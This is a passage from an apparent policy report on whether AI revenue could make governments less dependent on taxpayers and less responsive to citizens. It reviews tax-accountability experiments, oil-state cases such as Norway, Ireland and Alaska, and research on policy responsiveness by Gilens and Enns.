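Experiments on citizens avoid this problem by measuring demands directly. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran one with 1,863 adults in Blora, a poor Indonesian district with oil and gas, in the months before its 2010 election. Canvassers visited people at home and paid them for their time. The windfall group received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and heard that most of the district's revenue came from central transfers and natural resources. The tax group received 14,000 rupiah, then handed over 4,000 as a simulated tax to the district. Both groups therefore kept the same amount and saw a district budget of the same size.

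In the tax group, 81 percent of people wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76 percent in the windfall group. Paler also gave everyone a postcard to tell the government either that they were satisfied or that it should do better. Returning it meant walking to a mailbox, about ten minutes away on average. The tax made no difference to the return rate, which was around 78 percent in each group. It affected what people wrote, but only among those who had not heard how the district spent its money. In that half of the sample, the number of critical postcards minus the number of approving ones was equal to 77 percent of participants in the tax group and 71 percent in the windfall group.

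The other half learned that only about 30 percent of the budget went to programs and services for citizens. Their interest in monitoring the budget rose by 7 or 8 percentage points, more than the tax had raised it, and the gap between the groups' postcards disappeared. Once they knew about waste, people who thought of the budget as oil money and transfers minded it as much as the taxpayers did. According to FORRT's replication catalog entry on *Keeping the Public Purse*, Loomas and colleagues later reran Paler's code on her data and reproduced seven of eight claims. This supports her calculations, but it doesn't show that a new group of people would respond the same way.

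Why would paying a tax make anyone more demanding? Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, offers an explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. In her model, a citizen with income $y$ pays tax at rate $t$ and receives public services worth $G$. The citizen judges the result against a reference point $r$:

$$x = y(1-t) + G - r.$$

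Martin assumes that people treat their pre-tax income as rightfully theirs, so $r = y$. Without a tax, $x = G$, and even poor services count as a gain. With a tax, $x = G - ty$, and the citizen has a net loss unless services are worth at least as much as the tax.

Suppose that a government has 100 to spend per citizen, provides services worth 40 and wastes the rest, and that losses weigh twice as much as gains. The waste then lowers an untaxed citizen's satisfaction by 60 units and a taxed citizen's by 120. If protesting takes effort equivalent to 90 units and gives back as much satisfaction as the citizen lost to the waste, only the taxed citizen protests.

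Martin tested this in Uganda with a game in which a "Leader" divided a fund and a "Citizen" could pay to punish the Leader for keeping too much. When the fund came from a tax on the Citizen, willingness to punish was about 12 percent higher than when it came from outside. Among people with the most experience paying taxes in real life, it was 30 percent higher.

The model depends heavily on the reference point. Employees who have never seen their gross pay may regard their take-home pay as their income, and then the tax would not feel like a loss. A worker who lost a job to automation but still judged life by the old salary would be below the reference point despite paying no income tax. Loss aversion might then make that person more demanding. Martin did not test this case, but it is a reason to doubt that demands would simply fall along with tax payments.

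In Martin's game, the Citizen was given the money that was taxed. Real taxpayers mostly earn theirs, and Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, tested whether that matters. Her online participants played in pairs, with a $2 fund. The leader could keep the money or invest it in a pool that grew by half and was shared equally. The citizen could spend 5 cents to take 50 cents from the leader. Sjursen varied whether the pair had earned the fund by sorting pictures for five minutes, and whether the leader received the money directly or through a tax on the citizen.

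Citizens were more willing to punish when they had both earned the money and paid it as tax, by 0.19 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between participants. Neither earning nor taxation had a statistically significant effect alone, though both estimates were in the expected direction. Martin had found an effect from taxing unearned money, so it is unclear whether earning is necessary or only strengthens the effect. If it is necessary, taxes on wages would do more for accountability than taxes on unearned income. Sjursen draws roughly this conclusion and adds that governments that want more demanding citizens should collect tax after people are paid instead of withholding it from their pay.

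The effect of a tax also depends on whether people notice it. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported on games in Uganda that compared direct taxes, which people pay to the government themselves, with indirect taxes such as sales tax, which shops pass on in their prices. When both were equally visible, both made people more willing to pay to punish a leader. Hiding the indirect tax halved its effect and weakened people's sense of loss and their feeling that the budget belonged to them. In separate surveys, Ugandans underreported how much indirect tax they paid.

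The visibility of taxes also matters when interpreting tax data from rich countries. As de la Cuesta and colleagues note, workers often do not see payroll taxes, while an income tax usually appears on a payslip or an annual return. Labor-tax dependence counts both, so a government could replace its income tax with a less visible payroll tax without changing its labor-tax dependence, even though its citizens might then demand less of it.

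### Ownership without taxation

If citizens are demanding because they feel that public money is their own, a government or a campaign group might create that feeling without a tax, perhaps through a dividend paid from AI revenue. Falling labor taxes would then not have to make citizens less demanding. *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier experiments on the general idea by De la Cuesta, Martin and two coauthors in Ghana and Uganda. In the laboratory, strengthening people's sense of ownership made them more willing to punish leaders. A national survey experiment in Uganda also strengthened that sense but did not significantly change what people did, except among those who initially felt they had little political influence.

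Alvarado and colleagues tested the idea in Peruvian villages that receive a share of mining revenue. They told some residents about the part of the municipal budget that came from local taxes and others about the part from mining, and encouraged some in each group to see the money as theirs. The size of the budget stayed the same. The encouragement slightly increased people's sense of ownership of the tax money, but not of the mining money, and only among those who said they paid at least two kinds of tax. People who felt more ownership said they were more likely to monitor their local government, but they did not participate more or do more to punish it.

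The attempt to create a sense of ownership failed in the test that most resembles the AI case, where real public money came from companies instead of residents. But a few sentences in a survey are a weak treatment, and an annual payment might work better. The Peruvian result also depends on people who already paid some tax, and nobody has tried to create a sense of ownership in a population that pays none.

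Informing people better looks more promising, since in Blora it was enough to make the windfall group as critical as the taxpayers. Jonathan Weigel's field experiment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo suggests another route. He randomly chose neighborhoods where the government registered properties and collected a tax. As Sjursen describes the results, residents of those neighborhoods attended more town hall meetings and submitted more evaluations of the government. Alvarado and colleagues think the collection campaign led people to infer that the government was capable of providing something in return, so it was worth making demands of it. On this account, a state that was visibly rich and competent for some other reason might raise expectations just as well, even among people who had paid nothing.

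Citizens can make more demands of government without asking for things that benefit the public. Among the Peruvians who sent a message to their mayor, those told about tax revenue were more likely than those told about mining revenue to ask for something for themselves or their own group. A mayor could satisfy such requests with favors without improving the water supply.

### Whether governments give way

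None of these experiments shows that a government gives citizens more because they demand more. In the games, the leader is another participant with a dollar or two at stake, and a citizen can impose a penalty without organizing anyone else. Sjursen used a single citizen per leader to keep group behavior out of the results. Real protesters have to find each other, and a government can ignore or arrest them. The experiments also measured responses to a single payment or message, whereas people might live for decades without paying income tax.

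A government that dislikes its citizens' demands can also remove the tax that provokes them. Martin points out that Uganda has cut taxes before elections, apparently trading revenue for a quieter public. In 2006 it abolished its graduated tax, which all adult men had to pay, after the opposition made an issue of it. Many local observers believe that people then became less engaged with government. In 2012, almost $20 million in foreign aid disappeared from accounts in the prime minister's office, and Martin found no reports of protests. That year, market traders in the town of Lira, who paid fees to the council, dumped rotting garbage outside City Hall because the council had stopped collecting it. Collection soon resumed. The contrast fits her theory, but the traders also had garbage piling up in front of their stalls, which is a more immediate grievance than missing aid.

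Colombia offers better evidence about results because Martínez measured the services that governments delivered. But he studied a property tax increase of a few thousand pesos per resident, while the disempowerment argument concerns a fall in taxes on wages, perhaps a large one. Citizens used to good schools might keep asking for them when their tax bills shrink, and nobody in this literature has followed such a decline in taxes.

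Taxpayers can put pressure on a government by withholding payment. *Government performance, taxation and citizen participation* (Garfías and Timmons, 2011) used random audits of Brazilian municipalities and found that property tax revenue fell where auditors exposed corruption, probably because some residents stopped paying. People who owed no tax did not have that option, though they could still vote, complain and march, and might feel just as strongly that the money was theirs.

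## How far does the evidence from oil revenue carry over to AI?

Oil revenue and AI profits could both fund a government without much work from its citizens. They differ in who collects the money first, how easily it can leave the country and how many jobs disappear. The comparison is strongest for autocracies that host AI companies and weakest for old democracies, some of which have relied partly on windfalls for decades and stayed democratic. But every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials, so oil's history offers no evidence about a government that could also do without them.

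### Private profits

Oil-rich governments usually own the oil in the ground, whereas AI profits go first to private companies and a government gets only what it taxes. This difference matters less because oil profits outside the West also went mainly to private companies until the 1970s. A state can also collect money from one industry in several ways. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, about 58 percent of the Norwegian state's petroleum income in 2025 came from taxes and fees. The other 42 percent came from the state's stakes in oil and gas fields and from dividends from Equinor, an oil company in which it holds a majority.

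Norway justifies taking so much of its oil companies' profits by saying that the petroleum belongs to society as a whole. Governments have no such established claim to AI software, and they would find software harder to hold on to because, unlike an oil field, it can be moved. *Position*, the token-tax paper, describes how multinational companies cut their tax bills by transferring software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. A government that depends on profits that companies can move abroad has a strong reason to keep a few companies happy.

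Citizens also own some of the shares in AI companies. A retiree whose pension fund holds AI stocks bears part of any tax on AI profits, so a state funded by that tax would still depend on some of its people. But share ownership is very unequal, and any bargaining power that came from it would be just as unequal. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold the great majority of shares.

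AI may also generate less profit to tax than oil does. Oil is lucrative because cheap-to-extract deposits are scarce. If AI developers undercut one another, much of the gain will go to their customers as lower prices. A government could still collect some of it through sales taxes, but its own residents would pay them, so the revenue would not be a windfall.

### Countries with no AI company to tax

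Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries without a leading AI developer and argues that they have more to fear than the United States does. American voters can pressure a government that can tax, regulate or even seize AI companies, but voters in those countries have no such government to lobby.

A country in this position could lose wage taxes as foreign AI replaced local workers, and gain no revenue to replace them. Its government would then be short of money, so the evidence from oil states gives little reason to expect it to become more secure against its citizens.

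Citizens could still lose influence if their country depended on a foreign AI model. Leicht reports that the US government used export controls in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic and in effect cut off the rest of the world from Claude Fable 5, a leading model. If a country's economy ran on such a model, its government could do little about a decision in Washington to cut off access, however much it listened to voters. Policy would then follow public opinion less closely, whatever the source of the government's revenue.

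Some countries without an AI developer would still receive money from AI. Ireland taxes profits that American technology companies record there, and Norway's oil fund owns shares in many of the same companies. Leicht suggests that other countries could offer sites and electricity for American data centers in exchange for access to the best models. If an autocracy charged rent for hosting the data centers, it would fit Beblawi's definition of a rentier state better than the United States would, because the money would come from abroad.

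### Soldiers, officials and everyone else's job

Even rulers with oil money have always needed an army. They can pay soldiers well, but the soldiers may still refuse orders or stand aside in a coup. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government which recruits its forces from the population cannot harm that population too much. Automated forces would not constrain a ruler in either of these ways.

In their essays on the intelligence curse, Drago and Laine cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were autocracies that received a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman rapidly expanded its public services, while most people in Equatorial Guinea remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that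 AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could end that fear, and that a regime that had bought off its people could then return to repression.

If automated forces could replace troops and control crowds, estimates based on oil would understate the danger in autocracies, because every ruler in the data had to worry about both. But a ruler with automated forces would still depend on the people who build, supply and repair the machines. A government that bought them abroad could lose access in a dispute, and one with its own AI companies would need the cooperation of their engineers. These people would be far fewer than an army and easier to watch or pay off.

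In a democracy, this restraint matters mainly as a last resort. Automated police would not stop voters from removing a government at the next election, but they would matter if a defeated leader refused to leave office. The three proposed measures might show no change before that happened.

AI could also be worse than oil because it could affect more of the economy. Oil revenue comes in alongside the rest of the economy, so a government that loses it can go back to taxing its residents, as some Colombian municipalities partly did. If AI replaced most wages, that fallback would shrink.

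But widespread job loss could also make people harder for a government to ignore, since workers who lose their jobs have an obvious grievance and, in a democracy, a vote. Oil states are not a good test of how a government responds when much of its electorate loses its income at about the same time.

### Norway and the limits of good institutions

Oil has done its clearest political damage in countries whose institutions were already weak, whereas the companies earning most of the AI profits are in the United States, an old democracy. Drago and Laine accept that the resource curse has exceptions, and cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with relatively high levels of democracy escaped the harm. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's escape to good government alone, because it had a stable democracy and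 a capable, honest bureaucracy before it found oil. They call this path narrow because few countries start with such institutions, and they argue that the other way out, diversifying the economy, will appeal less to states that can rely on AI for revenue.

This is a reasonable warning for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of Drago and Laine's examples. It is less persuasive for rich democracies, many of which already have institutions roughly like those Norway had. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the resource curse, which gives considerable support to the view that established democracies are fairly safe. Their better reply to that view is that AI would weaken the institutions by replacing the people who staff them, which oil never did in Norway.

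According to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, published in October 2025, petroleum was expected to supply 695 billion of the central government's 2,280 billion kroner in revenue in 2025, or 30 percent. Taxes on the mainland economy (everything except offshore oil and gas) supplied 62 percent, and would have made up 90 percent of revenue without the petroleum money. Oil therefore lowers Norway's reliance on ordinary taxes by roughly 27 percentage points. The cautious cross-country benchmark, of 2 to 5 points on the 100-point democracy scale for each ten-point fall in that reliance, would predict a loss of 5 to 14 points. But Norway has had the top score since 1945, before and after it struck oil in 1969.

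The government also limits how much petroleum money it spends. It puts the income into a fund and aims over time to withdraw no more than the fund's expected real return, currently estimated at 3 percent a year. Even so, the fund has grown so large that withdrawals would cover 26.8 percent of budget spending in 2026 under the October proposal, compared with 21.5 percent in 2024.

Norwegians still fund much of their government through taxes. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* puts taxes and social contributions, excluding petroleum taxes, at just over 40 percent of mainland GDP in 2025, though the trend is downward. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large windfall while its residents keep working and paying tax. The Norwegian case cannot show whether the old institutions or the continuing taxes protected its democracy, because Norway always had both.

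Norway's recent budget politics look normal for a parliamentary democracy. Solsvik reports that an unpopular government faced tough negotiations with opposition parties to get its revised budget through parliament (*Norway raises oil gas revenue forecast to 78 billion for 2026*). The previous budget deal gave children in the first three grades a legal right to twelve free hours of after-school care a week (The Local, *Cheaper transport and dental care*, 2025). These are signs that parliament still matters and that voters still get benefits, though neither measures responsiveness.

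Norway also shows a practical problem with using revenue as a warning sign. The October 2025 budget forecast 521 billion kroner of petroleum cash flow for 2026. By May, the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) put it at 686 billion, almost a third more. The state seemed to become less dependent on its residents' taxes within seven months, although nothing about Norwegian government had changed.

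### Ireland and a few large taxpayers

Ireland's windfall resembles AI revenue more closely, because much of it comes from the profits of foreign technology companies. The country collected almost €33 billion in corporation tax in 2025 (NewsIreland.EU, *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent*, 2026). Its total tax receipts were €137 billion (The Irish Times, *State's total tax revenue has doubled since 2015*, 2026), so corporation tax made up 24 percent, about twice the average share among rich countries that Drago and Laine cite for 2022. Large American multinationals pay about three-quarters of Ireland's corporation tax (RTÉ, *Corporation tax makes up quarter of Ireland's tax revenue*).

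In *More concentration, more risk*, Cronin (2026) estimates that three corporate groups paid 46 percent of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024, and that two technology companies alone paid almost €11 billion. RTÉ identifies the three groups as Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly. Cronin, an economist at the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog, adds that future receipts depend partly on whether the technology companies' investments in AI pay off.

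Irish governments have spent most of this money on the public. They spend €5 of every €6 of corporation tax and save €1, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026). Turner (2026) reports in *Fiscal warning*, citing the council's December assessment, that government employment has grown by 50 percent since 2014, compared with a typical increase of 9 percent in rich countries. The council also estimates that the government would have run a deficit of almost €11 billion in 2026 without the corporation tax that the domestic economy cannot explain. The disempowerment argument predicts nearly the opposite of overspending on public services, though Irish citizens could lose those services quickly if one or two companies moved their profits elsewhere.

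Irish ministers had to explain their plans to critics, but nobody could make them change them. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Irish Finance Minister Reassures Watchdog of Corporate Tax Plan* (2025), the council objected to the government's plans before a parliamentary committee in December 2025, and the finance minister answered in a published letter. A year later, the council found that Ireland met only two of its seven tests for a sound budget framework.

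The large taxpayers may have had more influence. After the European Commission decided in 2016 that Apple owed Ireland about €13 billion in back taxes, the Irish government joined Apple, one of its biggest taxpayers, in fighting the decision, and lost in the EU's highest court in 2024. Ministers had a public-spirited reason, since Ireland attracts jobs partly by offering companies predictable taxes. Still, decisions like this might be a better place to look for early effects of AI revenue than the quality of elections.

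Ireland, like Norway, is a limited test because its citizens have kept their wages as well as their votes. A record share of its people are in work.

### Alaska and the politics of a dividend

Alaska's system most closely resembles proposals for sharing AI profits. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. Since 1982, it has paid residents an annual dividend from its Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income. In most years since 2019, withdrawals from the fund have supplied roughly half or more of the revenue the legislature can spend as it likes.

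Alaskans still followed what the state did with public money after they stopped paying state income tax. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, which left each resident with around $1,000. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship two years later after promising bigger payments. He then proposed deep cuts to public services, and opponents started a campaign to recall him.

A dividend can apparently give people a personal interest in how the government uses its money, which a few sentences in a survey failed to do in Peru. But much of the argument in Alaska has been about the size of the check, which competes with schools and other services for the same funds. The state's supreme court also ruled in 2017 that the check depends on a yearly decision by the legislature and governor. Kulveit and colleagues fear that payments from an AI-funded state would depend on the government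 in much the same way. Alaskans also pay federal income tax and can turn to federal courts, so Alaska offers little evidence about an independent country without taxpayers.

### Taxing AI as a safeguard

A government would have to tax AI to gain any independence from its citizens, so the design of the tax could affect how accountable the government stays. The token tax proposed in *Position* is a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The company whose computers run the model would check the number of tokens sold and report the tax due. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so countries without a developer would get a share of the revenue.

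The proposed token tax exempts business purchases and applies only to final consumption. A company that replaced its clerks with AI would owe nothing on the tokens, while someone who used a chatbot at home would pay the tax as part of the price. The tax works like a sales tax on residents, so it is unlikely to create a rentier state. Because it exempts businesses, it would also capture little of the profit from replacing workers. A higher tax on AI companies' profits would capture more of that profit, and would also make the government depend on a few large taxpayers, as in Ireland.

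Experiments suggest that people demand more of a government when they notice a tax, so printing the token tax on customers' bills might help a little. It would probably help less if those customers were living on government payments, because they would be handing back money the state had just given them. Some development economists have proposed the same arrangement for oil, in which the state distributes the revenue to citizens and then taxes part of it back, whereas Alaska distributes revenue without taxing it back.

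Norway's spending limit looks easier to copy. A government could put its AI revenue into a fund and spend only the expected return. Voters and parliament would then have years to notice the government coming to rely on this money, but the limit wouldn't prevent that reliance, since a growing fund pays for more of the budget each year.

### What the oil benchmark can supply

The direction of the effect is clearest in autocracies, where unearned revenue helps rulers avoid democratization. China and the United Arab Emirates both host AI developers, and neither is a democracy. The evidence from oil suggests that AI revenue would prolong their current regimes.

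In countries with weak institutions, the cross-country benchmark is a reasonable starting estimate of the size of the effect. In an established democracy whose people still work and pay tax, Norway's experience suggests an effect close to zero, even after half a century. Competitive elections before the money arrives, broad taxes afterward and a limit on spending all plausibly protect a country. But Norway had all three, so its success does not show how well any one would work alone.

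The lag of roughly five to ten years runs from when governments took control of the oil money. For AI, the equivalent starting point would be when a government begins to collect large sums from AI companies, which could be well after those companies have begun to replace workers. The lag could be shorter if automation removes wages and soldiers at the same time, but there are no past cases to estimate it from. The oil studies scored whole regimes, so they don't provide estimates of the size or lag of a fall in responsiveness.

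## How responsive are governments to public preferences now?

Political scientists have compared what people tell pollsters they want with what governments do, proposal by proposal, mostly in the United States. Popular proposals there have been more likely to become policy than unpopular ones, and national policy has matched majority opinion about half the time since the early 1980s. The claim that the government responds mainly to the affluent is less certain than it seemed for two decades, because Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a flaw in the best-known evidence for it.

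### Responsiveness and congruence

Researchers usually estimate responsiveness with the equation

$$\text{Policy}_i = \alpha + \beta \, \text{Preferences}_i + e_i.$$

For each proposal $i$, "Policy" equals 1 if the government adopts it within a set time and 0 if it doesn't, and "Preferences" is the share of the public in favor. The coefficient $\beta$ is responsiveness. The constant $\alpha$ is the government's tendency to adopt proposals regardless of their popularity, and $e$ covers all other influences on adoption. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, a proposal with 20 percent support has a 20 percent chance of adoption, and one with 80 percent support has a 50 percent chance.

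Congruence is the share of proposals on which policy matches what the majority wants, whatever the cause. A match is either a popular proposal that the government adopted or an unpopular one that it didn't. The government in the example is fairly responsive, yet it adopts only half of the proposals with 80 percent support. A government that adopted nothing would have a responsiveness of zero but would still match the majority on every unpopular proposal.

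The disempowerment argument is mainly about $\beta$. Congruence is easier to calculate and explain, but it can fall just because a legislature passes fewer bills of every kind. Neither measure proves that politicians followed the public, since both would also be high if people in power had persuaded the public to agree with them.

Studies that follow the same policy area over many years partly address that problem. Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that government spending tends to move after public opinion does, and that once spending has risen, people want smaller further increases. We would not expect that second pattern if politicians were simply manufacturing support for their own plans.

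### The claim that policy follows the affluent

Political scientist Martin Gilens assembled the largest dataset for estimating responsiveness in the United States. He collected poll questions about 1,779 proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002, and estimated what share of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income supported each one. He checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years.

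Proposals were more likely to pass if they had more support among the poor, middle-income people or the affluent, though the link was weaker for the poor. But these groups mostly want the same things. Across the proposals, support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among the poor and 0.94 with support among middle-income people, so a government that responded only to the affluent would appear to respond to all three groups.

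To separate the influence of different income groups, Gilens kept only proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. There were 723 such proposals for the poor and the affluent. He estimated that when support among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption rises from 20 to 47 percent. The same rise in support among the poor increases the chance from 34 to 35 percent. People in the middle did little better than the poor when they disagreed with the affluent.

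Gilens concluded that "actual government policy does not respond to the preferences of the median voter." In 2014, he and Benjamin Page added the positions of interest groups to the analysis and reported that average citizens have little or no independent influence, while the affluent and organized business have a good deal. If they were right, a measure of government responsiveness to ordinary Americans would start near zero, so it could hardly fall even if AI took away what little influence they had.

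Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, accepted that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because the affluent happen to agree with them, but argued that this is a poor substitute for influence. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that giving ordinary citizens more influence would have changed very few decisions. If middle-income people had got their way as often as the affluent in the cases that Gilens emphasized, only about 20 policy outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have changed, roughly 1 percent of the proposals.

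That 1 percent could grow if AI changed what people want. If AI made the affluent richer while many other people lost their wages, the two groups might disagree much more often about taxes and benefits. A government that had always followed the affluent would then start to defy the majority without changing its behavior.

The affluent people in Gilens's data are those at the 90th percentile of income. Enns puts that at a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The data therefore cannot be used to measure the influence of much richer people, such as billionaires or the owners of AI companies.

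### How the preference gap misleads

Enns showed that keeping only the proposals on which two groups disagree can make a government seem to ignore people who in fact influence it, even though this seems like a sensible way to find out which group the government follows. As an invented example, suppose a government considers four kinds of bill, in equal numbers.

| Kind of bill | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
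|---|---|---|---|
| Rich like it more, less popular | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Rich like it more, more popular | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Poor like it more, less popular | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor like it more, more popular | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Among bills that the rich like more, the adoption rate rises from 40 to 60 percent as support among the poor rises from 30 to 50 percent. Among bills that the poor like more, it rises from 20 to 40 percent as their support rises from 50 to 70 percent. But when all the bills are combined, the adoption rate averages 40 percent whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor support a bill, while it rises from 20 to 40 to 60 percent as support among the rich increases.

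This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined. Here it arises because the bills that the poor like more have high support among the poor but are adopted less often, which cancels out the upward trend within each pair.

Looking only at proposals on which the affluent and the poor differ makes this worse. If support for a proposal is more than 10 points higher among the affluent than among the poor, support among the poor cannot exceed 90 percent. If it is more than 10 points higher among the poor, support among the poor cannot be below 10 percent. The two sets of proposals therefore cover different ranges of support among the poor. In Gilens's data, more proposals also had higher support among the affluent, and these were more likely to pass than equally popular proposals that the poor liked better.

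Enns tested in three ways whether this explained Gilens's result. First, he generated 1,000 artificial datasets that resembled the real one but gave the poor and the affluent exactly equal influence. Gilens's method typically produced coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent on these datasets, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 it produced on the real data. A government that treated both groups equally could therefore have produced Gilens's finding.

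Next, he discarded some of the real proposals until the two sets had the same spread of support, and the apparent lack of responsiveness to the poor disappeared. Finally, he kept all 723 proposals but added a variable indicating which group liked each one more, so that the two sets could have different rates of adoption. The coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. On these estimates, if support among the poor rises from 20 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption rises from 34 to 56 percent for proposals the affluent like more, and from 13 to 28 percent for proposals the poor like more.

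The method had also produced strange results for other groups. Two studies that applied it to men and women found that policy did not respond to women's preferences, or even moved against them, though women are a majority of voters. When Enns applied it to parties, it implied that federal policy had not responded to either Democrats or independents for two decades. These results also disappeared after he corrected for the paradox.

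### What the correction leaves open

None of this proves that the poor have as much influence as the rich, because two different governments could have produced the same numbers in the invented table. One ignores the poor and adopts bills at a rate 10 points below their support among the rich. The other averages the two groups' support, giving them equal weight, but bills that the poor prefer are 20 points less likely to pass for a separate reason, such as business lobbying.

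Enns reached the same conclusion with further simulations. When he let only the affluent influence policy, his corrected method still estimated a coefficient of about 0.31 for the poor. The estimate for the affluent was about the same when he let only the poor influence policy. The groups' opinions are too similar, even on the issues where they differ by more than 10 points, so the original method can miss real influence and the corrected method can find influence where there is none.

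The lower success rate of proposals that the poor prefer still looks like a disadvantage. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, made this point to Enns in a blog exchange (Gelman, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?*, 2026) and doubted that the political conclusions had changed much. He thought most people had always understood the claim that politicians listen to the rich as relative. Enns answered that many had taken it literally, and that politicians lack the data to favor bills according to the gap between income groups, so something else must explain the difference.

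Enns also questions whether the affluent gain from it. In 1986, only 17 percent of them supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, as did 6 percent of the poor. Because the poor supported it even less, the model gives the cut a better chance of adoption than a proposal equally unpopular with the affluent but more popular with the poor. The 83 percent of affluent people who did not support the cut would probably not see that as an advantage. This argument is fair for unpopular proposals but less convincing for popular ones, where the affluent are more likely to get what they want if the poor are less enthusiastic than they are.

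Gilens and Page do not appear to have replied publicly to the 2026 paper. Their conclusion may still be right, particularly about people much richer than the 90th percentile, but these data cannot establish it.

Enns thinks the data can support an estimate for the public as a whole. Using all 1,779 proposals, he found that adoption was predicted both by public opinion and by the positions of 43 interest groups, which have little correlation with the public's. With the groups' positions held constant, he estimates that the odds of adoption were about 22 times as high for the most popular proposal as for the least popular. The corresponding ratio between the proposals business groups supported most and those they opposed most was about 11, but the difference between the two coefficients is not statistically significant.

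This is the best available evidence that American policy responds to public opinion overall. But it cannot show which part of the public influenced policy, because opinion in the whole population had a correlation of 0.95 with opinion among the affluent and the same correlation with opinion among the poor.

### Income groups in other countries

Researchers had noticed before 2026 that findings about the rich depend on the method used. Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies of the United States and other democracies. In about two-thirds of the comparisons between rich and poor, political decisions followed the preferences of the rich more closely. They followed those of the poor more closely in 12 percent and both groups' about equally in 5 percent, and the rest were ambiguous. Decisions also followed the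 preferences of the rich more closely than those of the middle class in about 60 percent of comparisons, though the gap was usually smaller.

The most common result, in 32 percent of comparisons between rich and poor, was that policy moved with the preferences of the rich and against those of the poor. This is odd if the two groups mostly agree. Elkjær and Klitgaard traced the result largely to whether a regression included one income group at a time or several together. After adjusting for other differences between studies, they estimated that regressions with several groups would produce it 59 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for regressions with one.

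When two groups have nearly identical opinions, a regression can't easily separate their effects on policy. It tends to attribute influence to the group whose opinions the poll measured more accurately. That is probably the rich, who are on average better informed about politics and so answer more consistently. The extreme result may therefore be due more to polling error than to differences in political power.

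Elkjær and Klitgaard also describe work by Elkjær and Torben Iversen on social spending in 21 rich democracies. Short-term changes in spending seemed to follow the preferences of the rich, but the middle class seemed to determine the long-run level. If the rich are better informed and simply know sooner which changes are coming or needed, researchers who study only the changes would mistake this foresight for influence.

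Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published versions of Gilens's study for Germany (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer), the Netherlands (Schakel), Norway (Mathisen) and Sweden (Persson). Their pooled data cover almost 2,000 poll questions from 1960 to 2016. In separate regressions for each income group, the link between support for a policy and its adoption is about half as strong for the middle as for the affluent, and about a quarter as strong for the poor. Among questions with a preference gap of at least 10 points, the links for the poor and the middle disappear.

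That last result relies on the step that Enns criticized, so it deserves little weight until someone repeats his checks on the European data. The comparison across all questions is more reliable, but it is still hard to interpret because the groups' opinions overlap. Taken at face value, it implies that policy is more skewed toward the affluent in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden than in the United States, although these countries have less inequality and cheaper election campaigns. Elkjær and Klitgaard found the same puzzling difference in their wider collection of studies.

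In Norway, more support for a policy in any income group made its adoption more likely. This fits the other signs that oil money has not stopped the Norwegian government from responding to its voters. The evidence is weak because the survey questions span 1966 to 2014 and nobody has used them to compare responsiveness before and after the oil money arrived.

In the European data, measured responsiveness also depends on who writes the poll questions. Within two years of the poll, the German government had adopted 57 percent of the proposals and the Swedish government only 13 percent. The German questions came from commercial pollsters, who tend to ask about whatever politicians are currently debating, while the Swedish ones came from academic surveys, so the gap may have little to do with how readily either government acts.

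### What Congress did with 103 issues

The most recent evidence for the United States compares what Congress did with what the majority wanted, without separating people by income. *Collective Representation in Congress* (2025) covers 103 major issues from 2006 to 2022, including health care, taxes, gun control and trade. Each year, a survey of tens of thousands of Americans described several important bills in neutral terms and asked whether people supported them. The researchers then traced what the House and Senate did with each bill.

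Congress matched majority opinion on 55 percent of the issues. It passed a popular bill on 38 percent and failed to pass an unpopular one on 17 percent. It failed to pass a popular bill on about a third of the issues and passed an unpopular one on only about an eighth, so most of its departures from majority opinion were failures to act. The public supported about four in five of the bills that Congress passed.

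The 55 percent match is only slightly better than chance. The majority supported 71 percent of the bills, and Congress passed 49 percent. If Congress had passed the same share at random, it would have matched the majority about half the time. Popular bills passed 54 percent of the time and unpopular ones about 41 percent, but with so few bills, that difference could easily be luck.

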